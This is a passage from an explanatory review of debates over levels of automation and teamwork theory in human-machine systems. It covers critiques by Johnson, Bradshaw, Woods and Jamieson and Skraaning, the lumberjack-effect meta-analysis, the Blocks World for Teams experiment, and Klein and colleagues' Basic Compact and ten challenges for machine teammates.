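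Two machines at the same level can differ greatly in how much they show the operator. One valve computer might show its choice with its reasons, its confidence and continuous progress updates, while another might show only "valve 12". Both are at the same level because both get the options, select an action and start it, but the first computer's operator has a much better chance of catching a mistake.

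The scale does register one kind of communication, but from level 7 to level 10 a machine ranks higher the less it tells the person. A machine that needs no approval and keeps its operator fully informed would rank below an equally capable machine that kept quiet, although reporting more does not make it any less able to act alone. The original table and the condensed list share this problem, because both use reporting to the other party as one of the elements that separate the levels. Neither helps a designer who wants a machine to be both very independent and very communicative.

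The four-function model does not have this fault, because its general scale from manual to automatic does not measure communication. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish the two valve computers. The teamwork objection thus applies to every scale that ranks machines by how much they do without people. Such scales are incomplete, but they can still be useful.

Most defenders of levels accept that they are incomplete. According to Kaber's summary of her commentary, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, Endsley found levels useful but wanted a model that treated level as one variable alongside the interface and other design factors. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe team design patterns, which supply some of what is missing. These diagrams show who holds which role and how the members of a team coordinate, and they extend older models of how people and machines divide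 tasks.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied operators in realistic simulators for twenty years, are among the harshest critics of autonomy levels, but they also warn against replacing levels with another single idea. Although teamwork and trust almost certainly affect how people work with automation, a designer who considered only these would also exclude options.

In 2019, Kaber went on to propose using both approaches in turn. Designers would use levels when they first conceive a system, to work out which divisions of labour are feasible, then apply coactive design, Johnson and Bradshaw's method, in detailed design and again when testing prototypes. This is a sensible compromise if levels are merely incomplete. But anyone who agrees with Woods, Klein, Bradshaw and Johnson would say it gets the order wrong, because the designer decides who does what before asking what each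 party will need from the other. The operator's role may already be settled by the time coactive design begins.

### Guidance for designers

The sixth and last objection is that levels give a designer almost no guidance on what to build. Johnson and colleagues agree with Parasuraman and colleagues that measuring human performance is useful, but say that the level itself is only a label. In their view, the designer can only build one system, try it, build another and compare the two.

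They return to the worked example to show what is missing. Suppose a designer lets the computer select an option as soon as it has the list, without waiting for the operator to ask. This looks like a step up in autonomy and would save a few seconds in the valve case, but it makes the system less directable, because the operator can no longer decide when the computer should choose or influence the choice beforehand. It also makes the system less transparent, because the operator no longer has access to the options. An operator who knew that a diver was working beside valve 12 could previously have spotted the valve on the list, but would now first hear of it after the computer had selected it.

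A designer could avoid the loss of transparency by removing the request but still displaying the list. The operator would then lose some control but no information. The designer is only likely to think of this after asking what the operator used the request step for, and would not be prompted to ask that by knowing that the level has gone up.

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan notes the criticism that levels give no guidance on system design and replies that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper". He and Verplank wanted to counter the belief that a system was either automated or not. This defence works for the 1978 table, but not for the four-function model, which he and his co-authors offered to designers as an objective basis for choosing.

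In the special issue, Sheridan also doubted that anyone could do much better. EE World quotes his view that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. So he accepts Johnson and colleagues' description of how designers work, but does not think another framework would change it. Johnson and colleagues think one could, because an analysis of who depends on whom has "a great deal of predictive power". In 2011, they supported this claim with the worked example, which predicts the effects of one change to one imaginary system.

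Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends levels as handy and argues that human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model with poor predictions is not handy in safety-critical work, and that lacking a replacement is no reason to keep a failed theory. They also doubt that finer levels would help. If designers used a separate hierarchy for each function and varied the level with the circumstances, the levels would fit each case more closely but provide less of the general prediction that was supposed to make them useful.

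Jamieson and Skraaning also give an example from oil drilling. At an engineering workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, said that a technical group on drilling automation had spent its last five or six meetings reviewing two sets of levels. He asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Chapman told Jamieson that the group considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose". One workshop is a small sample, but these engineers had given the idea a serious try.

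In designing highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning met questions that research on levels did not address. Should operators deal with many automated agents, each in charge of one component, or with a single agent that represents them all? Should one crew member talk privately with an agent, or should the whole crew hear the exchange? The answers would affect who knows what in the control room, yet the machines could be at the same level of automation in every case.

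Kaber cited the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, as evidence that practitioners find levels useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the standard is an agreement negotiated among interested parties and is not yet proven in operation. It excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both control the car's movement. The standard's adoption still shows that levels help people communicate. By Kaber's account, Mary Cummings, who studies human interaction with autonomous vehicles, similarly held that levels are useful for classifying systems but not for designing them.

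The remaining dispute is about why autonomy levels predict human performance so poorly. Kaber thinks researchers need more detailed descriptions and better data. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concepts are faulty, and ask how long researchers can excuse a theory as still being in its infancy. They put its age at 65 years, which is harsh because they count from the Fitts list, and the ten levels came a generation later. But both sides accept that a levels model should predict how people perform, and that experiments can test whether it does.

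### From "incomplete" to "myth"

By 2013, the critics were using stronger language. The article with the chart listed seven "deadly myths" of autonomous systems, including the ideas that autonomy varies along a single dimension and that levels of autonomy provide a useful scientific basis for "roadmaps", the long-term plans organisations use to steer development.

A 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, prompted the article. It was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, and the members included retired senior officers, technologists and academics. Several organisations had suggested to the task force how a set of level definitions could guide new designs. The members unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems, the successes and the missed opportunities. They recommended that the department abandon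 the debate over definitions of levels.

Bradshaw and colleagues quote at length the report's reasoning, which is more specific than its recommendation. The task force wrote that people often misread Sheridan's levels as implying that autonomy means delegating a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that the levels are discrete steps of increasing difficulty. The levels described what was happening inside a system, and the task force thought them unsuitable as development milestones.

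A mission consists of many functions, which change over time and often run simultaneously, and each can divide the work between human and machine differently at a given moment. Higher levels of autonomy are not necessarily harder to build, either. A thermostat that decides everything for itself is a simple device, while a computer that only suggests a diagnosis to a doctor may take years of work. In an article on driving automation, Technology and Society makes a related complaint that a scheme pointing in one direction, without establishing whether the destination is desirable, "makes for a poor roadmap".

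The task force's argument defeats the use of any version of the levels as a development plan. It is not an objection to the 1978 table itself, since the task force blames readers for misinterpreting it. It is also compatible with the four-function model and Endsley's version, which both let each function have its own level.

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues repeated the 2011 objections in shortened form and added that levels are not "human-centred", because designers who use them still have to specify separately that a machine should be usable, useful, understandable and observable. Their new support was the chart and the task force's verdict, and they reported no new experiment on levels. The claim that levels are a poor basis for roadmaps is well supported by the task force's reasons. The broader claim, that thinking in levels leads designers to build worse systems, rested on much the same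 arguments as in 2011, when the critics called levels incomplete.

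## Experiments that vary the level of automation

Experimenters test whether the level of automation predicts performance by having people do the same job with several versions of a machine that differ in how much the machine does alone. They then compare speed, mistakes, effort and how well people keep track of what is happening.

A stable relation between level of automation and outcome would support the scales, because designers could estimate the benefits and drawbacks of moving up a level. It would also make adjustable autonomy easier. After years of work on that approach, Johnson and colleagues still found it hard to predict how an adjustment would affect the whole system.

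If the critics of autonomy levels are right, two machines at the same level should give different results when only one keeps its user informed. Both sides could be partly right, so the most informative experiment would vary both the level and how well the machine keeps its user informed. The best-known experiments varied only the level.

### The lumberjack effect

The strongest evidence for scales is a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two other researchers gathered 18 experiments, most of them with students, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The hypothesis was that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails.

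Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), give the example of software that guides surgeons during an operation. Surgeons with the more automated version should work faster and more accurately than those with a simpler version as long as the software is right, but do worse if it makes an error.

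The 18 experiments had different tasks and measures, so Onnasch's team reduced each one to rankings. They ranked the designs from least to most automated, then ranked the results, counting two designs as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if every step up in automation improves the result, −1 if every step makes it worse, and 0 if there is no relation. If an experiment compares three designs and the most automated one beats the other two, which tie, tau is about 0.82.

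The team then averaged the experiments' scores for each outcome. The table gives the main results. Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the system. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least as far from zero as the one observed, in the predicted direction, if automation made no difference.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p | Individual results as automation increased |
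|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 | Better in twelve, no relation in three, worse in one |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 | Worse in five |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | Lower in six, no relation in four, higher in two |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | Worse in five, no relation in four, better in two |

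All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the gain in routine performance is strong. The workload result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and its average includes two experiments in which more automation instead made the work feel much harder.

The rankings also discard the size of each effect. A gain of five seconds counts as much as a gain of five minutes if both are statistically significant, and a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as no difference. Designers can therefore learn from the meta-analysis whether a change is likely to improve or worsen performance, but not whether the effect is large enough to matter.

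Onnasch's team separately analyzed six experiments in which the automation ranged from helping people assess a situation to choosing an action for them. The average tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second average could easily change with more data. The pattern is still plausible, because people who choose the actions themselves have a reason to keep following the process.

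The team advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it would be a serious problem if they took over badly from the automation. Earlier researchers had recommended a medium level to get the benefits of automation without the drawbacks, but the pooled results gave no sign of a level that did this. Johnson and colleagues had thought that levels could not provide practical guidance like this. But the advice applies only to designs that can be ranked by level, since none of the 18 experiments compared two designs that could not be ranked, such as the pilots' two ways of combining the autopilot and the automatic throttle.

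### Professionals at work

Students who learn a simple task in a few hours may not respond to automation as professionals do in their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. In one, airline pilots performed better with more automation. In another, the level of automation had no relation to air traffic controllers' results on any of the six outcomes that the meta-analysis tracked. The other two used military personnel. One group showed no relation, and the other did worse at the routine task with more automation. Four experiments are too few to establish a separate rule for professionals, but they show little sign of the lumberjack pattern.

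In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four older studies from nuclear control-room simulators, which reproduce a whole plant's behaviour. Two of the studies varied how much of an operating procedure the software carried out.

The first experiment ran in 2002 on a simulator at the French electricity company EDF. Participants completed routine work significantly more efficiently with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). Automation had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they could ignore the procedure software. The test's degrees of freedom also imply a sample of about a dozen people at most, which could easily miss a real negative effect.

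The second experiment, also from 2002, compared four degrees of procedure automation in the Halden laboratory in Norway. Response times, task performance and workload did not differ reliably between them. Contrary to the lumberjack prediction, situation awareness improved as automation increased, and the effect was large (a partial eta-squared of 0.30, a measure of how much of the variation a factor explains). But operators' ratings of their own difficulty in staying involved in the procedure did follow the prediction.

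The other two studies raised a different doubt. In 2009, automation at Halden took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power while operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so the researchers expected many of them to lose track of the process. They checked awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews, and a process expert recorded when a crew seemed to have lost track. Filtering left 17 probable cases. After experts examined each one, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The researchers did not vary the level of automation, so the study cannot show how performance changes between levels.

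For the 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had written six realistic scenarios and classified them by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification from records of what the automation had done. They counted how often controllers, safety protections and automatic programs acted, subtracted the number of times operators had to do the work by hand, and then did the same with durations instead of counts. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification of the scenarios, but they could not reproduce the experts' classification.

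This result is a problem for the scales because a level cannot be used to predict anything if people cannot agree on what it is. It does not directly affect the meta-analysis, since laboratory experimenters build their own levels and know which design automates more. But it makes the laboratory results harder to apply to a running plant, where dozens of automatic devices start and stop during a single scenario.

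### The dispute over the failed valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported what appears to be the second procedure experiment and argued that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues disagreed on five grounds.

Their most important objection was that the experiment tested a failure of the plant, not of the automation. In the simulator, a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose the automation they depend on. Software that helps operators deal with faults might well help them more when it does more of the work, so a good result with a stuck valve does not contradict the effect's prediction.

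Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and when something breaks, the operator needs to know whether it is open. They added that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' own ratings, which agreed with the lumberjack effect. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, with no calculation of whether that was enough to detect a difference.

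According to the 2020 article, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures. This is a problem for Jamieson and Skraaning if it is the same experiment that they listed in their 2018 table as showing no effect on routine performance.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The first objection still seems logically right. Their experiment is evidence that more automated procedures need not harm experienced crews during a plant fault, which is useful to control room designers. It did not test how such crews would cope if the procedure software itself gave a wrong instruction. Wickens and colleagues accept that laboratory results may not carry over to complex work, and they consider the matter open.

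Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also moved away from simple laboratory tasks and got results more favourable to the scales. In a complex control task, workload fell as the level of automation rose, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level. Balfe and colleagues thought a middle level could provide much of the benefit, perhaps more cheaply and simply. As with the stuck valve, though, the disruptions were problems in the work, not failures of the automation.

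### Blocks World for Teams

The critics Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) ran their own experiment in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, using a simple computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each move a figure around nine rooms to find coloured blocks, which they must deliver to a drop zone in a set order. Neither can see the other, and each sees only the blocks in the room it is in.

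The agent never made a mistake. It remembered every block it had seen and searched as most human players did, by trying the nearest room it had not yet visited. This design was meant to rule out over-trust. The agent reported only that it had finished a task, not where it had seen a block or which one it was carrying.

Each participant played once in each of four conditions, which Johnson and colleagues call treatments.

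| Treatment | What the person tells the agent to do | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each separate move, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined moves, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver a colour | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Which rooms to search, which colour to work on, and whether to look for a block or deliver one |

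Treatment 4 was at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the agent could finish the whole job without the person. The scale was less useful for ranking treatments 1 and 2, because the agent made no decisions in either. Johnson and colleagues therefore also used neglect tolerance, the time a person can ignore a robot before it stops being useful.

They predicted that each increase in autonomy would reduce the burden of managing the agent but make it more opaque, so that a teammate would find it harder to know what the agent was doing and would do next. At some point the opacity would cancel out the benefit, so the team with the most autonomous agent would not perform best.

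The 24 participants were students at Delft University of Technology, aged 19 to 39. Their answers clearly supported the first part of the prediction. At each higher level, they ranked the agent as less demanding and gave it fewer commands, but they ranked their awareness of its current and future actions lower. Both rankings were far beyond the threshold for statistical significance (chi-squared values of 34.2 and 49.7, against a threshold of 7.8).

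The evidence on performance is weaker. Average completion times improved up to a point and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues think this is because completion time varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while a typical coordination error added perhaps 30 seconds. They also note that 20 of the 24 participants (83%) were not fastest in treatment 4. About 18 would be expected by chance if the treatments made no difference, so this is very little evidence of an effect.

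Coordination errors give better support. The agent and the person wasted time holding blocks of the same colour almost exclusively in treatment 4, the only treatment in which the agent chose its own colour without telling anyone. The agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often in treatment 4 than in any other. Participants lost ten blocks in total, five in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

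Keeping the agent busy did not help either. Its idle time fell sharply from treatment 1 to treatment 4, but the pair entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks in every treatment. The agent's idle time was therefore a poor measure of the pair's performance.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants named treatment 3 and 17% named treatment 4. Treatment 3 was also the one they most wanted to play with again. Their reasons included that it was predictable, that it shared information, and that it was "automatic, but still have control". Some also called it the cleverest, although the agent in treatment 4 could do more by itself.

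These results partly support the use of levels. Burden and opacity both changed in step with the level, which is the kind of stable relation that supporters of levels look for. The critics also had to use the scale they had rejected a year earlier to order the treatments. The level was a poor guide only to how well the pair did the job.

The experiment's main limitation is that no condition paired the freedom of treatment 4 with an agent that announced which block it was going for, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out nearly all support for coordination. If such an agent had beaten the one in treatment 3, that would have been direct evidence that visibility and coordination matter more than the level of autonomy. Without that condition, the experiment supports the narrower claim in their conclusion, that more autonomy does not always improve the performance of the whole system.

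A second, smaller experiment suggests what the agent might have said. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had twelve people play the game in teams of two to eight and let them talk freely. Players could have finished without telling each other where the blocks were, yet typically about 60% of their communication was about block locations and progress. That share grew when the order of the blocks made the players more dependent on each other. They mostly discussed block locations and who would do what in easy games, and progress in harder ones. People evidently find this information worth sharing, although nobody measured how much slower a team would have been without it.

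### Different results at the same level

Some researchers have kept the automation the same and varied what people can see of it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on transparency, the practice of displaying what the automation is doing. Transparency helped people working with automation that controlled individual plant components, but the benefits did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that displays that work for a single controller will also work for automation that behaves more like an agent.

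The first result supports the critics, since performance changed while the degree of automation did not. The third is a problem for them, because automation that carries out whole procedures is closer to the machine teammates they have in mind. Agent-like automation might need a different kind of display, or people might need to be able to direct it as well as see it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

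NASA training slides nevertheless treat transparency as a remedy for the lumberjack effect, on the grounds that it supports situation awareness. Onnasch's team looked for such a benefit by comparing the kinds of display used in their 18 experiments. They found no relation, but did not conclude that good displays don't help, because they had so few experiments.

Research on driving gives another reason why a level of automation might not produce a fixed result. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis, drivers using either system had worse situation awareness than manual drivers if they were also doing something unrelated to driving. Unlike adaptive cruise control, a highly automated car lets the driver look away, so two people in identical cars could have very different awareness of the traffic, depending on what they do with that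 freedom.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies of partially automated driving also disagree about workload, with some finding it poorly suited and others finding it about the same as in manual driving. The level of automation alone cannot explain this disagreement, but differences in the roads, the drivers and the way researchers measured workload might.

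### AI agents that act more or less on their own

The designer of an AI agent also has to decide how much it should do before it consults its user. *Is it me or is it us* reports an experiment that compared agents with no, partial and high autonomy and asked participants how much they felt part of a team. People who worked with a partially autonomous agent felt more dependent on each other for the task than people whose agent had no autonomy. They also identified more with the team and were more likely to see the agent as a member of it rather than a tool.

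Raising autonomy from partial to high made no further difference, which is a little like the preference for treatment 3 in the blocks game. Participants' comments suggested that, from partial autonomy onwards, how the agent collaborated and whether it had humanlike features mattered more. But the feeling of being on a team does not measure the quality of the work, so the experiment does not show which agent would have helped its user most.

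The trade-off between burden and opacity is sharper in long tasks than it was in the game. If a coding agent asks for approval before changing each of forty files, the user has to answer forty questions and may stop reading them properly by the tenth. If the agent asks only once, at the end, the user has to understand forty changes together, including decisions the agent made in the first few minutes. To test whether the number of questions is what matters, an experimenter would need a third version that also works without stopping, but keeps a short running account of its decisions and lets the user interrupt. If users missed as many bad changes with this version as with the one that asks only at the end, the result would favour the scales. If they missed as few as users who approved each file, it would favour the critics.

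## Joint activity and the ten challenges

People playing the blocks game together tell each other where the blocks are and who is fetching which colour, although the rules don't require it. The theory behind the phrase "team player" tries to explain this kind of behaviour. It is older than the blocks experiments, and Klein, Woods and Bradshaw took most of it from Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studied how people talk to each other.

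### Clark's account of joint action

Clark called ordinary conversation a joint action, meaning that each person acts in coordination with the other. Each speaker has to follow the other while preparing a reply, judge when to start speaking, and notice whether the last remark was understood. They usually do this without a script or anyone in charge.

A solo pianist can slow down for a difficult passage without consulting anyone, but in a duet each pianist's timing depends on the other's, so both have to listen and adjust throughout. Two pianists playing their parts in separate rooms would not be playing a duet, even if they got every note right.

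Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended Clark's account from conversation to work in general. They define joint activity as an extended set of actions by parties who coordinate with each other. It might last a minute at a shop counter, or months when two researchers write a paper. The parties must intend to work together, and each one's work must depend on the other's. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly.

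Clark also described communication as a ladder of steps. The recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. Reaching a higher step is good evidence that the recipient completed the lower ones. If a colleague answers the question in your e-mail, she has evidently read it. The reverse inference is risky, because she may not have read an e-mail you sent, or may have read it and misunderstood.

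Klein and colleagues warned that conversation is a limited model for teamwork because it leaves out following a plan, taking orders from a leader and precise timing. They therefore also looked at relay races, driving in traffic and high school football coaching. They generalised their theory from these cases and from accident reports, but did not test it by comparing teams that met its requirements with teams that did not.

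### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues concluded that joint activity requires the parties to enter into a Basic Compact, be able to predict each other's actions, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground. The Basic Compact is an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together, keep coordinating, and signal before dropping out.

A convoy of two cars, an example adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, illustrates how people enter a Compact. Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If a friend arranges this and the two never confirm it with each other, small events can end the convoy. Bob might see Alice take several side streets, decide she is lost and turn off. Or he might take a wrong turn, and Alice might conclude that he now knows the way and drive on.

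If they confirm it, Alice has to slow down, stay behind clusters of traffic she would normally overtake, and avoid a shorter but more complicated route. Klein and colleagues regard this as typical of a Compact, in which at least one party relaxes some short-term goals for the sake of the joint activity.

Drivers on a motorway also have a Compact, although they have never met and share no goal except getting home safely. They enter it by joining the traffic and renew it continually by indicating, keeping to the rules and braking predictably. They can also repair gaps in what others know. A driver who sees trouble ahead may pump the brakes early to warn the driver behind, who may not be able to see it.

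A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to leave the Compact. The driver can turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car may not follow the usual rules. Leaving without warning is dangerous because other drivers still rely on that driver to follow the rules.

### How people keep and lose common ground

Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. It comes from their training, their history together, what has happened since they started work, and what they can all see in front of them.

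With enough common ground, people need very few words. Klein and colleagues describe a senior anaesthetist who returned to an operating theatre, glanced at the monitors and said that the patient's heart was beating fast. The junior anaesthetist replied that this was better than slow. The senior, unlike a visitor, could work out from this that the heart rate had dropped, that the junior had treated it, and that the treatment had overshot.

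People maintain common ground through what Clark called grounding. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe it as both signalling and checking. Speakers look for positive evidence that the other person has understood, such as an acknowledgement, a relevant reply or continued attention. How much evidence they need depends on the stakes. Friends chatting may be satisfied with a nod, while people negotiating a contract will check each other's understanding more carefully.

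Klein and colleagues think that people lose common ground all the time, and that no procedure can prevent it entirely. They describe one pattern as fundamental, in which one party wrongly believes the other knows something. The other party doesn't realise that they should know it, so they don't ask, and the first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

An airline dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas to Miami, explained the danger to the captain and got air traffic control to approve a new route. Later, the next control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on its original one. The captain accepted this because he assumed that the controller knew about the storms. The dispatcher could have explained why he had changed the route, but he was handling about thirty other aircraft and didn't know that the new route had been rejected.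 The aircraft got trapped behind the storms and circled until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through the bad weather to land.

A simulator study complicates Norman's thought experiment, in which a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably tell the captain. Researchers simulated a fuel leak in one wing for an airline crew. The captain suspected a faulty gauge and asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

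He explained afterwards that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he had managed to keep it level and assumed that the others knew about the leak. So a human colleague can be as uninformative as an autopilot, but the captain could ask him questions, and a better question would probably have got the answer.

A shared display does not by itself let people know whether their teammates have noticed what is on it. During a US Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large screen that showed the whole battlefield to everyone in the command post. The brigade commander had heard about the event on his radio and saw it on the screen, but he couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it. He thought it important enough to do an aide's job and radio the staff member to point it out.

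### The list of ten

The chapter ended with six requirements for machines that work with people. Later in 2004, a shorter article by the same four authors and Robert Hoffman expanded them into ten challenges. The article used "agents" to mean software and robots that act with some independence.

| | Challenge | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic Compact | Commit to the joint work and signal if it cannot continue |
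| 2 | Adequate models | Keep track of what the others intend and how their work is going |
| 3 | Predictability | Act in ways others can anticipate, and anticipate theirs |
| 4 | Directability | Let people change its behaviour as conditions change |
| 5 | Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, goals and next actions obvious |
| 6 | Interpreting signals | Notice and make sense of the others' signals |
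| 7 | Goal negotiation | Convey its goals and revise them with the others |
| 8 | Collaboration | Treat every plan as provisional and open to discussion |
| 9 | Attention management | Point others to what matters without swamping them |
| 10 | Cost control | Help keep down the effort that coordination takes |

Challenges 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 concern what each party can see, predict and change about the other. The remaining five concern what the parties agree on and the effort needed to maintain that agreement.

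The five authors suggested using the list as a blueprint for designing and evaluating systems, or as a set of warnings about how technology can disrupt coordination. It works better as a set of warnings, because it identifies what a designer should look for but does not specify how predictable or negotiable a machine has to be, or what to do when two challenges conflict.

### Five challenges about agreement

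To fulfil a Basic Compact (challenge 1), a machine must accept the joint goals and its role in reaching them, help maintain common ground, and signal when it is unable or unwilling to continue. In 2004, software agents could do a limited version of this with each other. Researchers had given groups of agents an explicit formal model of shared intentions, with a general rule that an agent tells its teammates if it has failed or is about to fail. With this rule, programmers did not have to write a separate procedure for every possible failure.

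The authors thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the kind of Compact that people have with each other. But even the limited rule would have helped the Comair pilots. Their autopilot signalled that it was dropping out only when it disconnected, and an earlier warning would have given them more time to act.

Challenge 2 requires a machine to adequately model the people it works with. It should detect whether they are having trouble or following a standard course, what has blocked them and how they have adapted. The authors reported that few agents at the time could interpret an operator's signals with any real understanding.

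Klein and colleagues use the example of a web service that gives driving directions. In 2004, such services could find the fastest route, the shortest route or one without motorways, but not the least confusing route, because that depends on which roads and landmarks the traveller already knows. A friend giving directions would probably begin by asking how well you know the area.

Challenge 7 is goal negotiation. When the situation changes, a machine has to convey its current and possible goals so that people can discuss them, and it has to be able to change those goals. The planning software of the time took in a set of goals and produced a complete plan, as if the plan would cover everything that might happen. "Ten Challenges" describes this as incompatible with what researchers knew about coordination. The agent in treatment 4 of the blocks game had the same weakness, because it chose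 which colour to pursue and gave its partner no chance to object.

Collaboration (challenge 8) covers how the parties work out what to do once they have a goal. The paper calls for every part of an autonomous system to support give and take, with understanding, planning and action proceeding in small steps that any party can question.

Klein and colleagues cited an early example, the collaboration management agent of James Allen and George Ferguson, which supported mixed teams of people and robots. It tracked the overall plan from the reports it received, looked for failures that were becoming more likely, and assessed changes that others proposed. When a problem was too much for one agent, it could recruit a more capable one. It also adapted its messages to the recipient, since most software can't use a graphical display that would help a person. Klein and colleagues thought it was a good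 start but expected more ambitious goal negotiation to need further research.

All of this takes time and effort, which is why cost control is the tenth challenge. Klein and colleagues list four kinds of coordination cost:

- Synchronisation: waiting for one party to finish before another can start.
- Communication: the effort of handing work over.
- Redirection: the time people spend going the wrong way after a change of plan, before everyone has heard about it.
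- Diagnosis: the extra work of finding a fault when many parties are involved.

A 400-metre relay team of twenty-four would have fresher runners than the usual team of four, but would lose more time in handovers than it gained. Machines can also add work to tasks that used to be simple. For example, a doctor checking how a patient is responding to an anaesthetic may have to watch a monitor for thirty seconds after the first measurable reaction.

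The parties cannot cut these costs just by signalling less, because that makes a breakdown more likely. If they work to establish common ground early, a few words are enough later. The authors also thought that machines should adapt to their operators rather than the reverse. They acknowledged that this conflicts with predictability, because operators may find it harder to anticipate a machine that keeps adjusting to them.

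The most practical work they cite on the effort of coordination was by Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, whose software estimated whether the benefit of interrupting a user was likely to outweigh the disruption. The coding agent that asks before changing each of forty files makes no such estimate, and leaves its user to do all the work of coordination.

### Are machines teammates?

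William Clancey, a computer scientist who studied how people and software work together, objected in 2004 to calling any of this teamwork. He argued that software agents pursue artificial goals that people set for them, while a person who collaborates has a project of their own and is conscious of it. He thought joint work involving agents was too shallow to be called collaboration either, and he preferred to call the machines assistants.

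Klein and colleagues largely accepted his description of the machines but kept the vocabulary of teamwork. They thought the concept could guide designers towards automation less likely to surprise its users. They also warned against copying features of human teams that serve no purpose in a machine, and compared this to insisting that aeroplanes flap their wings because birds do.

Woods and Charles Billings had already raised a related doubt, arguing that people coordinate so much better than machines that human-machine teams will always be difficult to design. They were also sceptical of machines that try to sense an operator's mental state and adjust to it. Woods later co-wrote the ten challenges, so the list does not assume that machines can equal human teammates.

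Klein and colleagues imagined that some future machines might join a team the way a young child or a novice does, taking language too literally, anticipating badly and missing nuances. The human partner would have to make up for what the machine could not do. They point out that an adult who washes dishes with a five-year-old does less washing but has to watch the child, so the help doesn't necessarily save any effort.

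Clancey's objection is a good one if calling a machine a teammate implies that it has commitments of its own, but the ten challenges don't depend on its having them. An autopilot can warn its crew that it is close to its limits without caring about the crew. The word "teammate" could still do harm, because people expect a teammate to remember what they agreed and to mention problems. A user who expects this of a machine that cannot do it is like the captain who assumed that the controller knew about the storms.

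Johnson and Alonso Vera of NASA took the other side of the argument. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that "teaming intelligence" is among the most important things that intelligent machines still lack, and that without it they can perform worse, recover less well from trouble or even fail to be viable at all. On this view, the asymmetry that Billings and Woods described is partly an engineering problem that researchers have neglected. Experiments can help show how far engineers can reduce it.

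### How language models establish common ground

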